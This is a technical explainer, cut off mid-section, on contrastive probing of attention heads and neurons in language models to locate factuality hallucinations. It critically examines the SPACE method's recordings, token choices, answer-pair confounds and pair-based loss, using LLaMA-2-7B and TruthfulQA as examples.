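# Contrastive probing of attention heads for factuality-associated neurons in language models

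## Attention heads, neurons and probes

Contrastive probing finds the parts of a language model whose activity differs between correct answers and hallucinated ones (fluent answers that are false or unsupported). Researchers pair the same question with a correct answer and with a hallucinated one, run the model on both texts, and record the numbers each part produces. They then train small classifiers, called probes, to tell the two sets of recordings apart. They keep the parts where the probes do best and describe them as associated with factuality.

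In *One SPACE to Rule Them All*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) named the method "contrastive neural probing" and made it one stage of SPACE, a procedure that edits a model's activations to reduce two kinds of hallucination at once. They train the probes with a loss computed on pairs of examples and use them to select a set of attention heads.

### One token through one layer

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaMA-2-7B, the example model used here. It is small and old by now, but anyone can inspect its internals, which probing requires, and much of the work on hallucination uses this model or others of about its size.

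A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LLaMA-2-7B turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes it through 32 layers. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, with one addition from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this running total the residual stream.

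The attention block comes first. It has 32 heads working in parallel, and the heads are the only place where information moves from one token to another. For the current token, a head computes a query of 128 numbers. For that token and every earlier one it computes a key and a value, also of 128 numbers each. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by √128, gives the earlier token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values:

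$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. The result is again 128 numbers, which a per-head probe takes as input.

Next, the layer concatenates the 32 head outputs into a vector of 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_O$. Each number in the result is a blend of all 32 heads, so studying one head alone requires recording its output before $W_O$. The layer then adds the blended vector to the residual stream.

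The feed-forward block looks at one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by two matrices to get two lists of 11,008 numbers, $g$ and $u$, bends the first list with a smooth curve (the SiLU function), and multiplies the lists entry by entry. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, write the result for entry $j$ as

$$z_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j)\, u_j$$

Each $z_j$ is the activation of one neuron. Every neuron has a fixed output vector of 4,096 numbers. The block multiplies each output vector by its neuron's activation, sums the results, and adds the total to the stream. A neuron's activation therefore controls only how much of its fixed vector goes into the stream, and with which sign. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token.

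The sizes come from Hugging Face's *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf / config.json*, the configuration file of the model's chat version. They give 32 × 32 = 1,024 candidates for a search over heads and 32 × 11,008 = 352,256 for a search over neurons. The number of neurons is not much lower in smaller models. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) count 348,160 in Gemma 3 4B. Large open models have millions.

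A head's 128 numbers are best studied as a whole vector, because nothing in the architecture gives a single coordinate a meaning of its own. Ferrando and colleagues show this algebraically for linear networks, and the argument carries over to heads. The steps that produce a head's values and the multiplication by $W_O$ are both linear, so one could apply any rotation to the 128 coordinates, undo it inside $W_O$, and get a model with identical outputs. In the feed-forward block, SiLU acts on each entry separately and breaks this symmetry, which makes a single neuron more likely, though not certain, to mean something by itself.

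Authors use "neuron" for different things. Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for the feed-forward values, as do most of the studies that look for hallucination in single neurons, including *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). But *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 4,096 neurons per layer for LLaMA-2-7B, which is the width of the residual stream. In *Two Birds with One Stone* (2025), the preprint of the SPACE paper, Wang, Li and colleagues write of identifying "neurons", but they rank and intersect heads. A reader who took the word literally would expect them to pick out a few single values among 352,256, when each head they select is a group of 128 values.

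### Probes and their scores

A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property from a language model's internal representations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this idea as simple before discussing its limitations. The language model stays frozen while the classifier is trained.

Logistic regression on one head's output is about the plainest case there is. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, a method that steers a model through its attention heads, used this form:

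$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle \theta, x \rangle) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_{128} x_{128})}}$$

The vector $x$ contains the head's 128 activations at the last token of a question and its answer, and $\theta$ contains 128 weights. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the products, and maps the sum to a number $p$ between 0 and 1, with a sum of zero giving 0.5. Training adjusts the weights so that $p$ is high for correct answers and low for false ones. LLaMA-2-7B requires 1,024 probes, one per head, and each uses only its own head's activations.

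A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of a head's activations, so when it does well, the information was already there in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. A large neural network trained on the same activations might learn to compute for itself whether an answer is true, and its success would then be weak evidence about the head. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe for this reason.

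Two scores are common, and both should be computed on answers not used to train the probe, because with 352,256 neurons and a few thousand answers, some neurons will separate the training answers by luck.

Accuracy is the share of answers that the probe labels correctly. It is easy to misread because it depends on how common errors are. In experiments by Vankadaru and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hallucinated on 20.8% of medical questions. A probe that labeled every answer as correct would have reached 79.2% accuracy without detecting any hallucinations.

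AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1.0. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does giving every answer the same score. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 0.863.

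A single neuron can also have an AUROC well below 0.5 if it is reliably less active on hallucinated answers. Such a neuron is as useful as one that is reliably more active, so Vankadaru and colleagues count whichever of AUROC and 1 − AUROC is larger. AUROC does not set a cutoff, so a user who wants warnings still has to decide which score should trigger one. A good ranking does not determine how many false alarms that cutoff will produce.

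### Two kinds of hallucination and the tests for them

A factuality hallucination contradicts verifiable facts. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that, when asked about Thomas Edison's contributions, credits him with the first practical telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell invented.

A faithfulness hallucination departs from the instructions or the supplied context, or contradicts itself. For example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true, but it is still a faithfulness hallucination because the user asked for a translation. SPACE relies on this division between factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. There are other ways to classify hallucinations, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations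 in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they overlap.

The standard test of factuality in this literature is TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer falsely because of a popular misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The benchmark therefore tests for the repetition of common human errors, not for other mistakes such as inventing a date of birth for an obscure chemist.

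Each question comes with a set of true reference answers and a set of false ones, which makes multiple-choice scoring possible. The model writes nothing in this mode; the tester computes the probability that it assigns to each reference answer. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer gets the highest probability. MC2 is the probability of all the true answers divided by the probability of all the answers, true and false:

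$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum p_{\text{true}}}{\sum p_{\text{true}} + \sum p_{\text{false}}}$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02 to the true answers to a question, and 0.04 and 0.01 to the false ones. MC2 for the question is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. MC1 is zero because a false answer has the highest probability.

When the model writes its own answers, Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model could therefore get a perfect truthfulness score by always answering "No comment", so a second score measures whether the answers are informative. True\*Info is the product of the two scores. In the SPACE experiments, unmodified LLaMA-2-7B-Chat gave truthful answers 66.9% of the time and informative ones 86.1% of the time, for a True\*Info of 57.6%.

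Multiplying the truthful rate by the informative rate can overstate the share of answers that are both true and informative, because the two qualities tend to trade off within a single answer. The best model that Lin and colleagues tested in 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, and another 42% were informative but false, so 63% were informative in total. The product of 58% and 63% is about 37%, well above 21%. A fine-tuned language model usually judges the answers, and in the original tests it agreed with human ratings of truth 90 to 96% of the time.

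Probing studies also use the reference answers as training data. Li and colleagues rearranged the benchmark into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, with an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question. A probe that labels every answer false would be right about 56% of the time on these pairs, so 56% is a fairer baseline for accuracy than the 50% expected from random guessing.

TriviaQA is a large collection of general-knowledge questions that tests whether a model can recall facts. PDTB, the Penn Discourse Treebank, is a collection of texts annotated to show how one statement relates to the next, for example as its cause or in contrast to it. Wang and colleagues use questions about these relations to test faithfulness.

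PDTB is a rather indirect test of whether a model sticks to its context, but its score can fall sharply when True\*Info rises. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, TruthX, an earlier method for editing activations, raised the True\*Info of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat from 57.6% to 63.6% but lowered its overall PDTB score from 17.4 to 5.8. SPACE was meant to remove this trade-off, which is why the method searches for heads that matter for both scores.

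### What it means to locate a hallucination

If a probe on one attention head reaches an AUROC of 0.80 on new answers, what is a researcher claiming when she says she has located hallucination in that head?

The claim about a head may be only that a probe given the head's 128 numbers can tell hallucinated answers from correct ones better than chance. The probe's held-out score is enough evidence for that.

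A head's probe score cannot show that the head is more informative than other heads. All the heads and neurons write into one shared residual stream, and later layers read from it, so the same information can turn up in hundreds of places. Testing whether a head is special requires comparing it with units that the search did not select, preferably random sets of the same size. Cavus and colleagues also check for near-duplicates, because a probe built to keep only a few units will pick more or less arbitrarily among neurons whose activations rise and fall together.

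A researcher may instead mean that the head causes the error. If so, changing the head's output while the model runs should change how often the model hallucinates, while changing random heads by the same amount should not. Gao and colleagues state that predictive accuracy establishes a correlation and that a causal claim requires an intervention. A head could perfectly encode a mistake that other parts of the model produced, even if no later part of the model used that information.

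In practice, one of these claims can hold when another fails. The neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected predicted hallucination, and silencing them had a small effect on accuracy, but most of them had close substitutes elsewhere in the model. Vankadaru and colleagues could detect hallucination from the activations of all four of their models, but a few hundred random neurons worked about as well as the chosen ones, and steering the chosen neurons did not reliably reduce hallucination.

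## Answer pairs and the activations recorded from them

SPACE starts by running a language model on pairs of short texts that differ only in the answer. Wang and colleagues call this stage neural activation profiling. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" The correct answer is Canberra, and a common mistake is Sydney. In their preprint of June 2025, they join the question to each answer in turn and put the same instruction in front, which produces two inputs:

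$$(I, q, a^+) \quad \text{and} \quad (I, q, a^-)$$

Here $I$ is the instruction, $q$ is the question, $a^+$ is Canberra and $a^-$ is Sydney. The researchers run the model once on each finished text, without generating new text, and store the activations of every head in every layer. In LLaMA-2-7B, this yields 1,024 × 128 = 131,072 numbers per token.

The researchers then sort the recordings by head and train each head's probe on its own vectors, which are labeled correct (from texts like the Canberra one) or hallucinated (from texts like the Sydney one). Wang and colleagues run the whole procedure twice, once with factuality questions and once with faithfulness questions. They train on a 20% sample and keep the rest for evaluation. If they sample by question, the training sample contains about 163 TruthfulQA questions.

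Pairing removes a large confound, the differences between questions. Attention only goes backward, so the two texts in a pair produce identical activations at every token before the answer. A probe that used the activations at the question mark would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, however hard or easy the questions were. Any signal a probe finds at later tokens must come from the answer, alone or in combination with the question.

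### Before or after the output matrix

Because $W_O$ blends the heads, Li and colleagues record each head's output before that step. Wang and colleagues describe a different place in their preprint. They write the state of the model after the attention block as

$$x^{l+\frac{1}{2}} = \mathrm{Norm}_1\left(x^l + \mathrm{MHA}(x^l)\right)$$

where $x^l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$ and MHA is the whole multi-head attention block, $W_O$ included. They then collect this vector and have it "partitioned by attention heads". In LLaMA-2-7B that would mean cutting 4,096 numbers into 32 slices of 128.

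The sizes fit, but the slices are not head outputs. Divide $W_O$ into 32 × 32 blocks of 128 × 128 numbers each, and let $W_{s,k}$ be the block that carries head $k$ into slice $s$. Leaving out the normalization, slice $s$ of the vector is

$$x^{l+\frac{1}{2}}_{[s]} = x^l_{[s]} + \sum_{k=1}^{32} W_{s,k}\, h^k$$

The sum runs over all 32 heads, and the first term contains everything earlier layers wrote into those 128 coordinates. Slice $s$ would be the output of head $s$ only if the first term and every block in the row except $W_{s,s}$ were zero, and $W_{s,s}$ left the head's numbers unchanged. Nothing in training pushes a model toward these conditions.

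A researcher who cuts the residual stream vector into one piece per head can credit the wrong head. Suppose a layer has two heads that output one number each, 2 for head A and 5 for head B. The output matrix computes 0.5A + B for the first coordinate and A − B for the second, which gives 6 and −3. If the stream already held 10 and 1, it now holds 16 and −2. A researcher who labels the first half "head A" records 16, of which head A contributed 1, head B contributed 5 and earlier layers contributed 10. Now suppose that head A outputs 2 for every text, while head B outputs 5 for Canberra and 1 for Sydney. The number labeled "head A" is 16 for Canberra and 12 for Sydney. A probe separates the two texts perfectly using this number, so the researcher credits head A, even though its output was the same for both.

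The normalization mixes the slices slightly further, because it rescales each number by a factor that depends on all 4,096. (LLaMA-2-7B normalizes the input to each block rather than the sum, so for this model the formula is only schematic.)

The wording may be loose, and Wang and colleagues may have recorded the heads before $W_O$, as Li and colleagues did. Much of their notation follows the earlier method, and they compare SPACE with it. The code would show which activations they recorded, but their entry for code in the preprint's checklist is "To be announced soon." Until someone can check, a "head" in the SPACE results could be either an attention head or a block of 128 stream coordinates. The probe accuracies would be real measurements in both cases, but they would be evidence about particular heads only in the first.

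This matters more than it would for a method meant only to detect hallucinations, since single heads are often not the best place to detect them. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) compared a linear probe on the best single head with one on the last layer's output, averaging over three question sets. The last-layer probe did much better for Llama 7B (an AUROC of 0.777 against 0.640) and Vicuna 7B (0.884 against 0.780). The single-head probe did better for Gemma 2B (0.735 against 0.702), and there was almost no difference for Llama 3.1 8B. Probing heads is useful mainly because it identifies a small part of the model, and that advantage is lost if the part is mislabeled.

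### Which token to record

A text of fifteen tokens gives fifteen recordings per head, so researchers must choose which to use. Li and colleagues use the recording at the last token of the answer, where attention can reach the whole text. Wang and colleagues do not say in their preprint which position they used.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the choice of token makes a large difference. They define the exact answer tokens as those that, if modified, would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what follows them. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city founded in 1913", the exact answer is "Canberra", while the last token is part of a date irrelevant to the question.

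They let four models answer questions freely, labeled each answer as correct or wrong, and trained linear probes at different layers and tokens. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the signal was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the answer went on, and peaked at the exact answer tokens. It rose again toward the end of the text but stayed below that peak. The AUROCs below are for two of the models, using the layer chosen for each token position on validation data.

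| Token | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, math | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The gain from moving to the exact answer ranges from 2 to 18 points. In the first row, the probe reaches 0.76 before the model has written anything, probably because it picks up whether the question is of a sort the model tends to get right, a clue that answer pairs remove.

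Orgad and colleagues probed whole layers, so their result may not carry over to single heads. A head's output could be informative at "Canberra" but useless three tokens later if the head no longer attends to "Canberra", and another head could be informative only at the end. The choice of token could therefore change which heads a search finds, as well as how well their probes perform.

Wang and colleagues put an instruction in front of each text to "prompt the extraction of precise answer tokens", and they cite Orgad and colleagues as the reason. But Orgad and colleagues prompted an instruction-tuned model to find the exact answer in an existing response, and then took the activations at that position. Comparing token positions does not show whether an instruction at the start of the text makes the activations more informative.

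In one ablation (a test that removes or replaces one component), Wang and colleagues replaced the true answer tokens with random ones, and SPACE's scores fell. This is weak evidence about position, since random text in place of the answers would destroy the difference between Canberra and Sydney at every position.

When the supplied answer is a single word, the problem mostly disappears because the last token is also the last exact answer token. TruthfulQA is harder because an answer such as "nothing in particular happens" has no single decisive word. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024), a variant of the method of Li and colleagues, averages each head's activations over several of the last tokens, with the number of tokens chosen by trial. The detector in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) learns to select tokens and classify them at the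 same time. Averaging is simpler but dilutes a signal concentrated in one token. Learned selection avoids this dilution but adds a component that can learn to rely on something irrelevant.

### Supplied answers and the model's own

In the Australian example, the researcher supplied both answers, as Li et al. did with TruthfulQA. Orgad et al. and Suresh et al. instead probe answers that the model generated.

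A model's activations depend only on the tokens so far, so they are the same whether the model writes "Sydney" itself or someone later feeds it the same prompt followed by that word. The choice between generated and supplied answers instead affects which texts get into the data. Supplied answers come already labeled and paired, but the false ones may be things the model would never write. A probe could then do well by separating sensible text from strange text, which is of little help with the plausible errors that models actually make.

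A model's own errors matter most in use, but they are awkward to collect. Someone has to grade the answers, and the errors cluster on hard questions. They also don't come paired with correct answers. A model that always answers Canberra, for example, never gives the hallucinated answer needed for a pair. Sampling several answers to each question helps when the model is inconsistent. When Suresh and colleagues added sampled answers to the training data of their single-head probe for Llama 7B, its average AUROC on new sampled answers rose from 0.782 to 0.865. Some of that gain may have come from having more training data rather than from the kind of answer added.

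Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, tested how well earlier findings generalize to more realistic data. They first repeated a 2023 experiment by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using one layer's activations at the last token. Most of the false statements were made by replacing a value in a true statement with a random one, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". The network was trained on all topics but one and tested on the topic left out. The repeated experiment reached an accuracy of 0.83 for Llama 2 7B at layer 16, the same as the original.

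Next they rebuilt the false statements so that the model would assign them about the same perplexity as the true ones. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

so a text whose every token has probability 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. For each true statement, Servedio and colleagues listed all the other values that the data allowed (every other country, say, for a statement about where a city is) and computed the perplexity of each version. They kept a fact only if the true version was among the lowest tenth, on the assumption that the model then knows it. They drew the false version from those with a perplexity less than 10% above that of the true one, favoring the lowest.

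On the rebuilt data, accuracy at layer 16 was 0.74 for probes trained on the old statements and 0.77 for probes trained on the new ones. The old figure for the same five topics was 0.83, so most of the signal survived. The averages hide a lot of variation, though. Accuracy on cities barely moved, while on animals it fell from 0.79 to 0.58 with the old training data and to 0.63 with the new. (There were only 116 animal statements, so those two figures are rough.)

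The third test used the models' own answers. Servedio and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times, had GPT-4o mini grade the answers, and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. They trained new probes on these answers and tested them on questions from a quiz website that the training data did not include. Accuracy averaged 0.59 for Llama 2 7B at layer 16 and did not exceed 0.58 for OPT-6.7B at any layer they tried. Adjusting the cutoff between true and false did not help. These probes were also trained on generated answers, so a failure to transfer from artificial sentences does not fully explain the low accuracy.

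The drop may partly reflect the choice of questions and token, so it is too early to conclude that the earlier signal was an artifact of easy data. Picking questions that a model gets right half the time balances the classes and removes question difficulty as a clue, but it also selects the facts on which the model is least consistent, where any probe may have little to find. (Gao and colleagues, in their search for single neurons, instead keep questions whose ten sampled answers are all right or all wrong.) Servedio and colleagues also used the last token, which was often far from the best one in tests by Orgad and colleagues. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so it is hard to know how much each contributed to the drop. The 0.59 still means that a high score on supplied pairs is a poor guide to how a probe will do on a model's own borderline answers.

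### What else differs within a pair

Canberra is Australia's capital, but Sydney is more famous and appears far more often in ordinary text. A head that responds to famous place names would separate this pair without any information about capitals, as it would every other pair where the false answer is the better-known city.

Using the same words in both correct and wrong answers controls for word frequency. For a second question, "Which city hosted the 2000 Summer Olympics?", Sydney is correct and Canberra is wrong. With this question added, each name appears once in a correct answer and once in a wrong one, so a probe that only recognizes names classifies two of the four answers correctly.

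Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, apply this idea strictly. In one task, an ant moves around a grid and the model has to judge whether a statement about its final position is true. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves. A probe given only the statement has an AUROC of exactly 0.500. With the path included, a probe on the small model Qwen3-0.6B reaches 0.704 on paths of two or three moves and only 0.581 on longer ones, which the model mostly cannot follow.

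Hiding the question is a useful check on any set of pairs, since a probe that still works must be relying on the answer alone. Villuri and colleagues ran this check on a second task, in which the model judges whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The probe's AUROC was 0.962 with the right premises and 0.817 with the premises removed, so a large part of the signal did not depend on whether the conclusion followed. Negation is an easy way to write a false answer, but apparently one of the worst for this purpose. When the false conclusion was a negated version of the true one, the AUROC without premises was 0.933. When it used the same words with the roles swapped, the AUROC without premises fell to 0.592, while the AUROC with premises was still 0.915.

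A check that hides the question would need short answers for the Canberra pair, such as "Canberra" and "Sydney". The full sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" repeats the question, so hiding the question would change nothing.

Length and completeness are a bigger problem with generated answers. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and then predicted correctness from ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format. On a model of 4 billion parameters, these features reached an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, against 0.818 for the probe on the model's activations. The features did so well because the models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize from the text. With supplied answers, a researcher can choose pairs with the same number of tokens and the same punctuation. Truncating the longer answer is riskier because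 it may turn a true statement into a false one.

Style is harder to count, but TruthfulQA has a clear example. For one of the questions that Li and colleagues use as an illustration, the gold standard answer is "I have no comment." A probe that detects polite refusals would label it correctly without testing any claim about the world. Writing both answers from one template, such as "The capital of Australia is ___", and changing only the decisive word removes most such differences. Many misconceptions don't fit a template, however, because they can be stated in a few words but need an explanation to correct.

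The last difference is likelihood. If a model assigns a higher probability to Canberra than to Sydney, a probe may detect only how expected the word was. Matching true and false statements on perplexity controls for this. The probes of Servedio and colleagues still reached 0.74 to 0.77 on matched statements, where the false version often had the lower perplexity, which is decent evidence that the probes used something besides likelihood. But matching can also remove part of what the researcher is looking for, because a model that has learned the capital of Australia should assign a higher probability to Canberra for that reason. Excluding all such cases leaves the ones where the model's knowledge has the least effect on its predictions.

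When matching is impractical, researchers can instead measure how well the simple features do by themselves and count only what the activations add. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), answer length and the probability of the sampled tokens already predict whether a solution will be correct. Early in the reasoning, the activations add little to these features and question difficulty across questions, but the activations still separate two answers to the same question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of only 2.4 percentage points over the best baseline using prompt features, which is within the noise. Both results favor comparing answers to the same question, as SPACE does.

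Two answers to the same question can still differ in fame, length, style or likelihood, and Wang and colleagues report no matching on any of these in their preprint. A probe trained on their recordings can therefore rely on whichever of these differences best separates the answers.

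## The contrastive loss and the probes it trains

After sorting the recordings by head, Wang and colleagues train the probes. Li and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether a single answer was correct. A SPACE probe instead takes two answers at a time, and its output depends on how similar they are.

The probe first converts a recording $x$ into a feature $f(x)$, which can be one number or a short list of numbers. For two recordings $x_i$ and $x_j$ from the same head, it multiplies the matching entries of the two features, adds up the products (this is the inner product), and applies the sigmoid function:

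$$p_\theta(x_i, x_j) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle)$$

The training loss $L_{\text{ctr}}$ is the binary cross-entropy between these outputs and a set of labels $y_i$. With $p$ short for $p_\theta(x_i, x_j)$, it adds up the following quantity over $N$ pairs and divides the sum by $N$:

$$-\,y_i \log p \;-\; (1 - y_i) \log(1 - p)$$

A pair labeled 1 adds $-\log p$ to the sum, which is close to zero when $p$ is close to 1 and grows without limit as $p$ falls toward 0. A pair labeled 0 adds $-\log(1 - p)$. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, per pair, so a useful probe must have a lower average loss.

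Wang and colleagues call $y_i$ "the label" and $p$ the probability that the pair is true. They do not say in the preprint which pairs get a label of 1 or how they choose $j$ for a given $i$.

If $y_i$ were just the label of answer $i$, the pair (Canberra, Sydney) would have the label 1 and (Sydney, Canberra) the label 0. The inner product is the same in either order, so no probe could do better than 0.5 on these two pairs. If a 1 instead meant that both answers are correct, any two hallucinated answers would need a negative inner product. A one-number feature cannot satisfy this for every pair among three hallucinated answers, because at least two of any three nonzero numbers have the same sign.

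A pair presumably gets a 1 if its answers belong to the same class (both correct or both hallucinated) and a 0 otherwise. This fits the loss's stated aim of separating the two classes as far as possible. Each question contributes one correct and one hallucinated answer, so two answers of the same class always come from different questions.

As an example, take a one-number feature. Two correct answers score 2 and 1.5, and a hallucinated answer scores −1.

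| Pair | Product | $p$ | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1.5 | 3 | 0.953 | 1 | 0.049 |
| 2 and −1 | −2 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.127 |
| 1.5 and −1 | −1.5 | 0.182 | 0 | 0.201 |

The average loss is 0.126, far below 0.693, because the two classes have opposite signs.

Training lowers the loss by following its slope. For one pair, the slope with respect to $f(x_i)$ is $(p - y)\, f(x_j)$. For the pair 2 and −1, this is 0.119 × (−1) = −0.119 for the correct answer and 0.119 × 2 = 0.238 for the hallucinated one. Gradient descent moves each score against its slope, so the 2 rises a little and the −1 falls by about twice as much. The effect on a like pair is the reverse: a low score and a high score of the same class pull toward each other's sign. (Training actually changes the probe's weights, not the scores, so all the answers move together.)

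The preprint also defines $f$ only vaguely, as "the feature representation obtained from the probe activation". The simplest choice is the weighted sum from logistic regression, $f(x) = \langle \theta, x \rangle$. If a head has several probes, $f(x)$ could be the list of their weighted sums. A larger network would also fit the description, but its score would be weaker evidence about the head.

### What the loss cannot tell apart

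Flipping every sign gives the correct answers scores of −2 and −1.5 and the hallucinated answer a score of 1. The products are still 3, −2 and −1.5, so the loss is still 0.126. Probes with weights $\theta$ and $-\theta$ have the same loss on any data. When $f(x)$ is a list of numbers, any rotation of the features also leaves the loss unchanged.

A trained probe therefore sorts the answers into two groups without indicating which group is correct. Logistic regression does not have this problem. If a correct answer has a score of 2, flipping the sign lowers its probability from 0.88 to 0.12, which raises the loss sharply.

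To classify a new answer with a SPACE probe, a researcher needs the labeled answers. One option is to average the feature over the correct ones, which gives 1.75 in the example. If a new answer scores −0.8, its product with this average is −1.4, so $p$ is about 0.20 and the researcher would classify the answer as hallucinated. Wang and colleagues must have used some rule like this, because they report accuracies for their probes, but they do not describe it.

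The symmetry also makes the loss harder to minimize. If all the weights are zero, every feature is zero and every $p$ is 0.5. The slope with respect to the weights is also zero, so gradient descent can't move a probe that starts there. Logistic regression can start from zero weights without getting stuck because its loss is convex (bowl-shaped). Starting a SPACE probe from random weights avoids the problem, but two runs can still end with opposite signs.

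### Centering the scores

The example works because zero happens to lie between the two classes. Suppose instead that a head's output contains a single useful number, which is 5 for every correct answer and 3 for every hallucinated one. This separates the classes perfectly. Logistic regression with an offset can place its boundary at 4:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(4x - 16)$$

This gives 0.982 for a correct answer and 0.018 for a hallucinated one.

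The pair loss does badly on the same head. With $f(x) = wx$, the product of the probe's outputs is $25w^2$ for two correct answers, $9w^2$ for two hallucinated ones, and $15w^2$ for an unlike pair. All three are positive for any nonzero $w$, so the probe always gives an unlike pair a probability above one half of belonging together. At $w = 1$, an unlike pair has a loss of about 15. Shrinking $w$ toward zero lowers the loss on unlike pairs but raises it on like ones. With equal numbers of like and unlike pairs, and half of the like pairs correct and half hallucinated, the best possible average loss is about 0.691, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

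Subtracting the average of 4 fixes this. The scores become 1 and −1, so matching pairs have a product of $w^2$ and mismatched pairs have a product of $-w^2$. The loss can then get arbitrarily close to zero. An offset inside $f$ would have the same effect.

Wang and colleagues mention neither centering nor an offset, though they may well have centered the data in their code. The normalization in their formula for the recorded vector does not replace centering, because it works on the numbers within one token's vector and does not subtract an average over answers. Li and colleagues' formula for logistic regression also has no offset, though standard software adds one by default.

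The damage is probably smaller with 128 numbers than with one. If some combination of a head's activations is nearly constant across all the texts, a linear probe can use it as an offset. But some heads may have no such combination, and a search that uses uncentered activations could rank such a head low because its scores are far from zero, even if they separate correct and hallucinated answers well.

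Differences between questions are harder to remove. Suppose a head scores Canberra 6 and Sydney 4, and for the question about smashing a mirror, it scores the true answer 1 and the seven years of bad luck −1. The correct answer scores 2 higher both times, so the head ranks the answers correctly within each question. But the like pair (6 and 1) has a product of 6, while the unlike pair (6 and 4) has a product of 24. Centering turns the four scores into 3.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −3.5, which gives the two correct answers (3.5 and −1.5) opposite signs. Logistic regression on these scores also fails, because no cutoff puts 6 and 1 on one side and 4 and −1 on the other.

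Subtracting the Sydney recording from the Canberra recording would work, because it cancels everything the two texts share. The same is true for the mirror question, and both differences equal 2. SPACE collects its recordings in matched pairs, but the printed loss does not subtract one from the other, so variation between questions stays in the features as noise.

### More pairs, but not more answers

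A loss on pairs may be attractive because it provides more training examples. A sample of 163 questions, each with one correct and one hallucinated answer, gives 326 recordings per head. Logistic regression trains on these 326 examples, but the same recordings can form 326 × 325 / 2 = 52,975 pairs.

Every pair reuses the same 326 answers, so the pairs don't provide 160 times as much information. If the Sydney recording is odd in some way, it is odd in all 325 of its pairs. A probe with 128 weights can overfit a sample of this size under either loss. *Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which also trains probes on attention heads, uses logistic regression with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. The total loss printed for SPACE has no such penalty.

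Contrastive losses are most useful when a large trainable network produces the feature and there is no fixed list of classes to predict, as when matching photographs of the same face. A probe on one head separates two classes with known labels, and may compute only a single weighted sum. The pair loss has no obvious advantage over logistic regression here.

### TruthX and its two spaces

The contrastive loss in TruthX, the editing method that raised truthfulness but lowered the PDTB score, uses larger recordings of the model's activity. Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024) record the outputs of whole attention blocks and whole feed-forward blocks. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, each recording has 4,096 numbers. They use these recordings to train an autoencoder, a network that converts its input into a shorter code and then rebuilds the input from that code.

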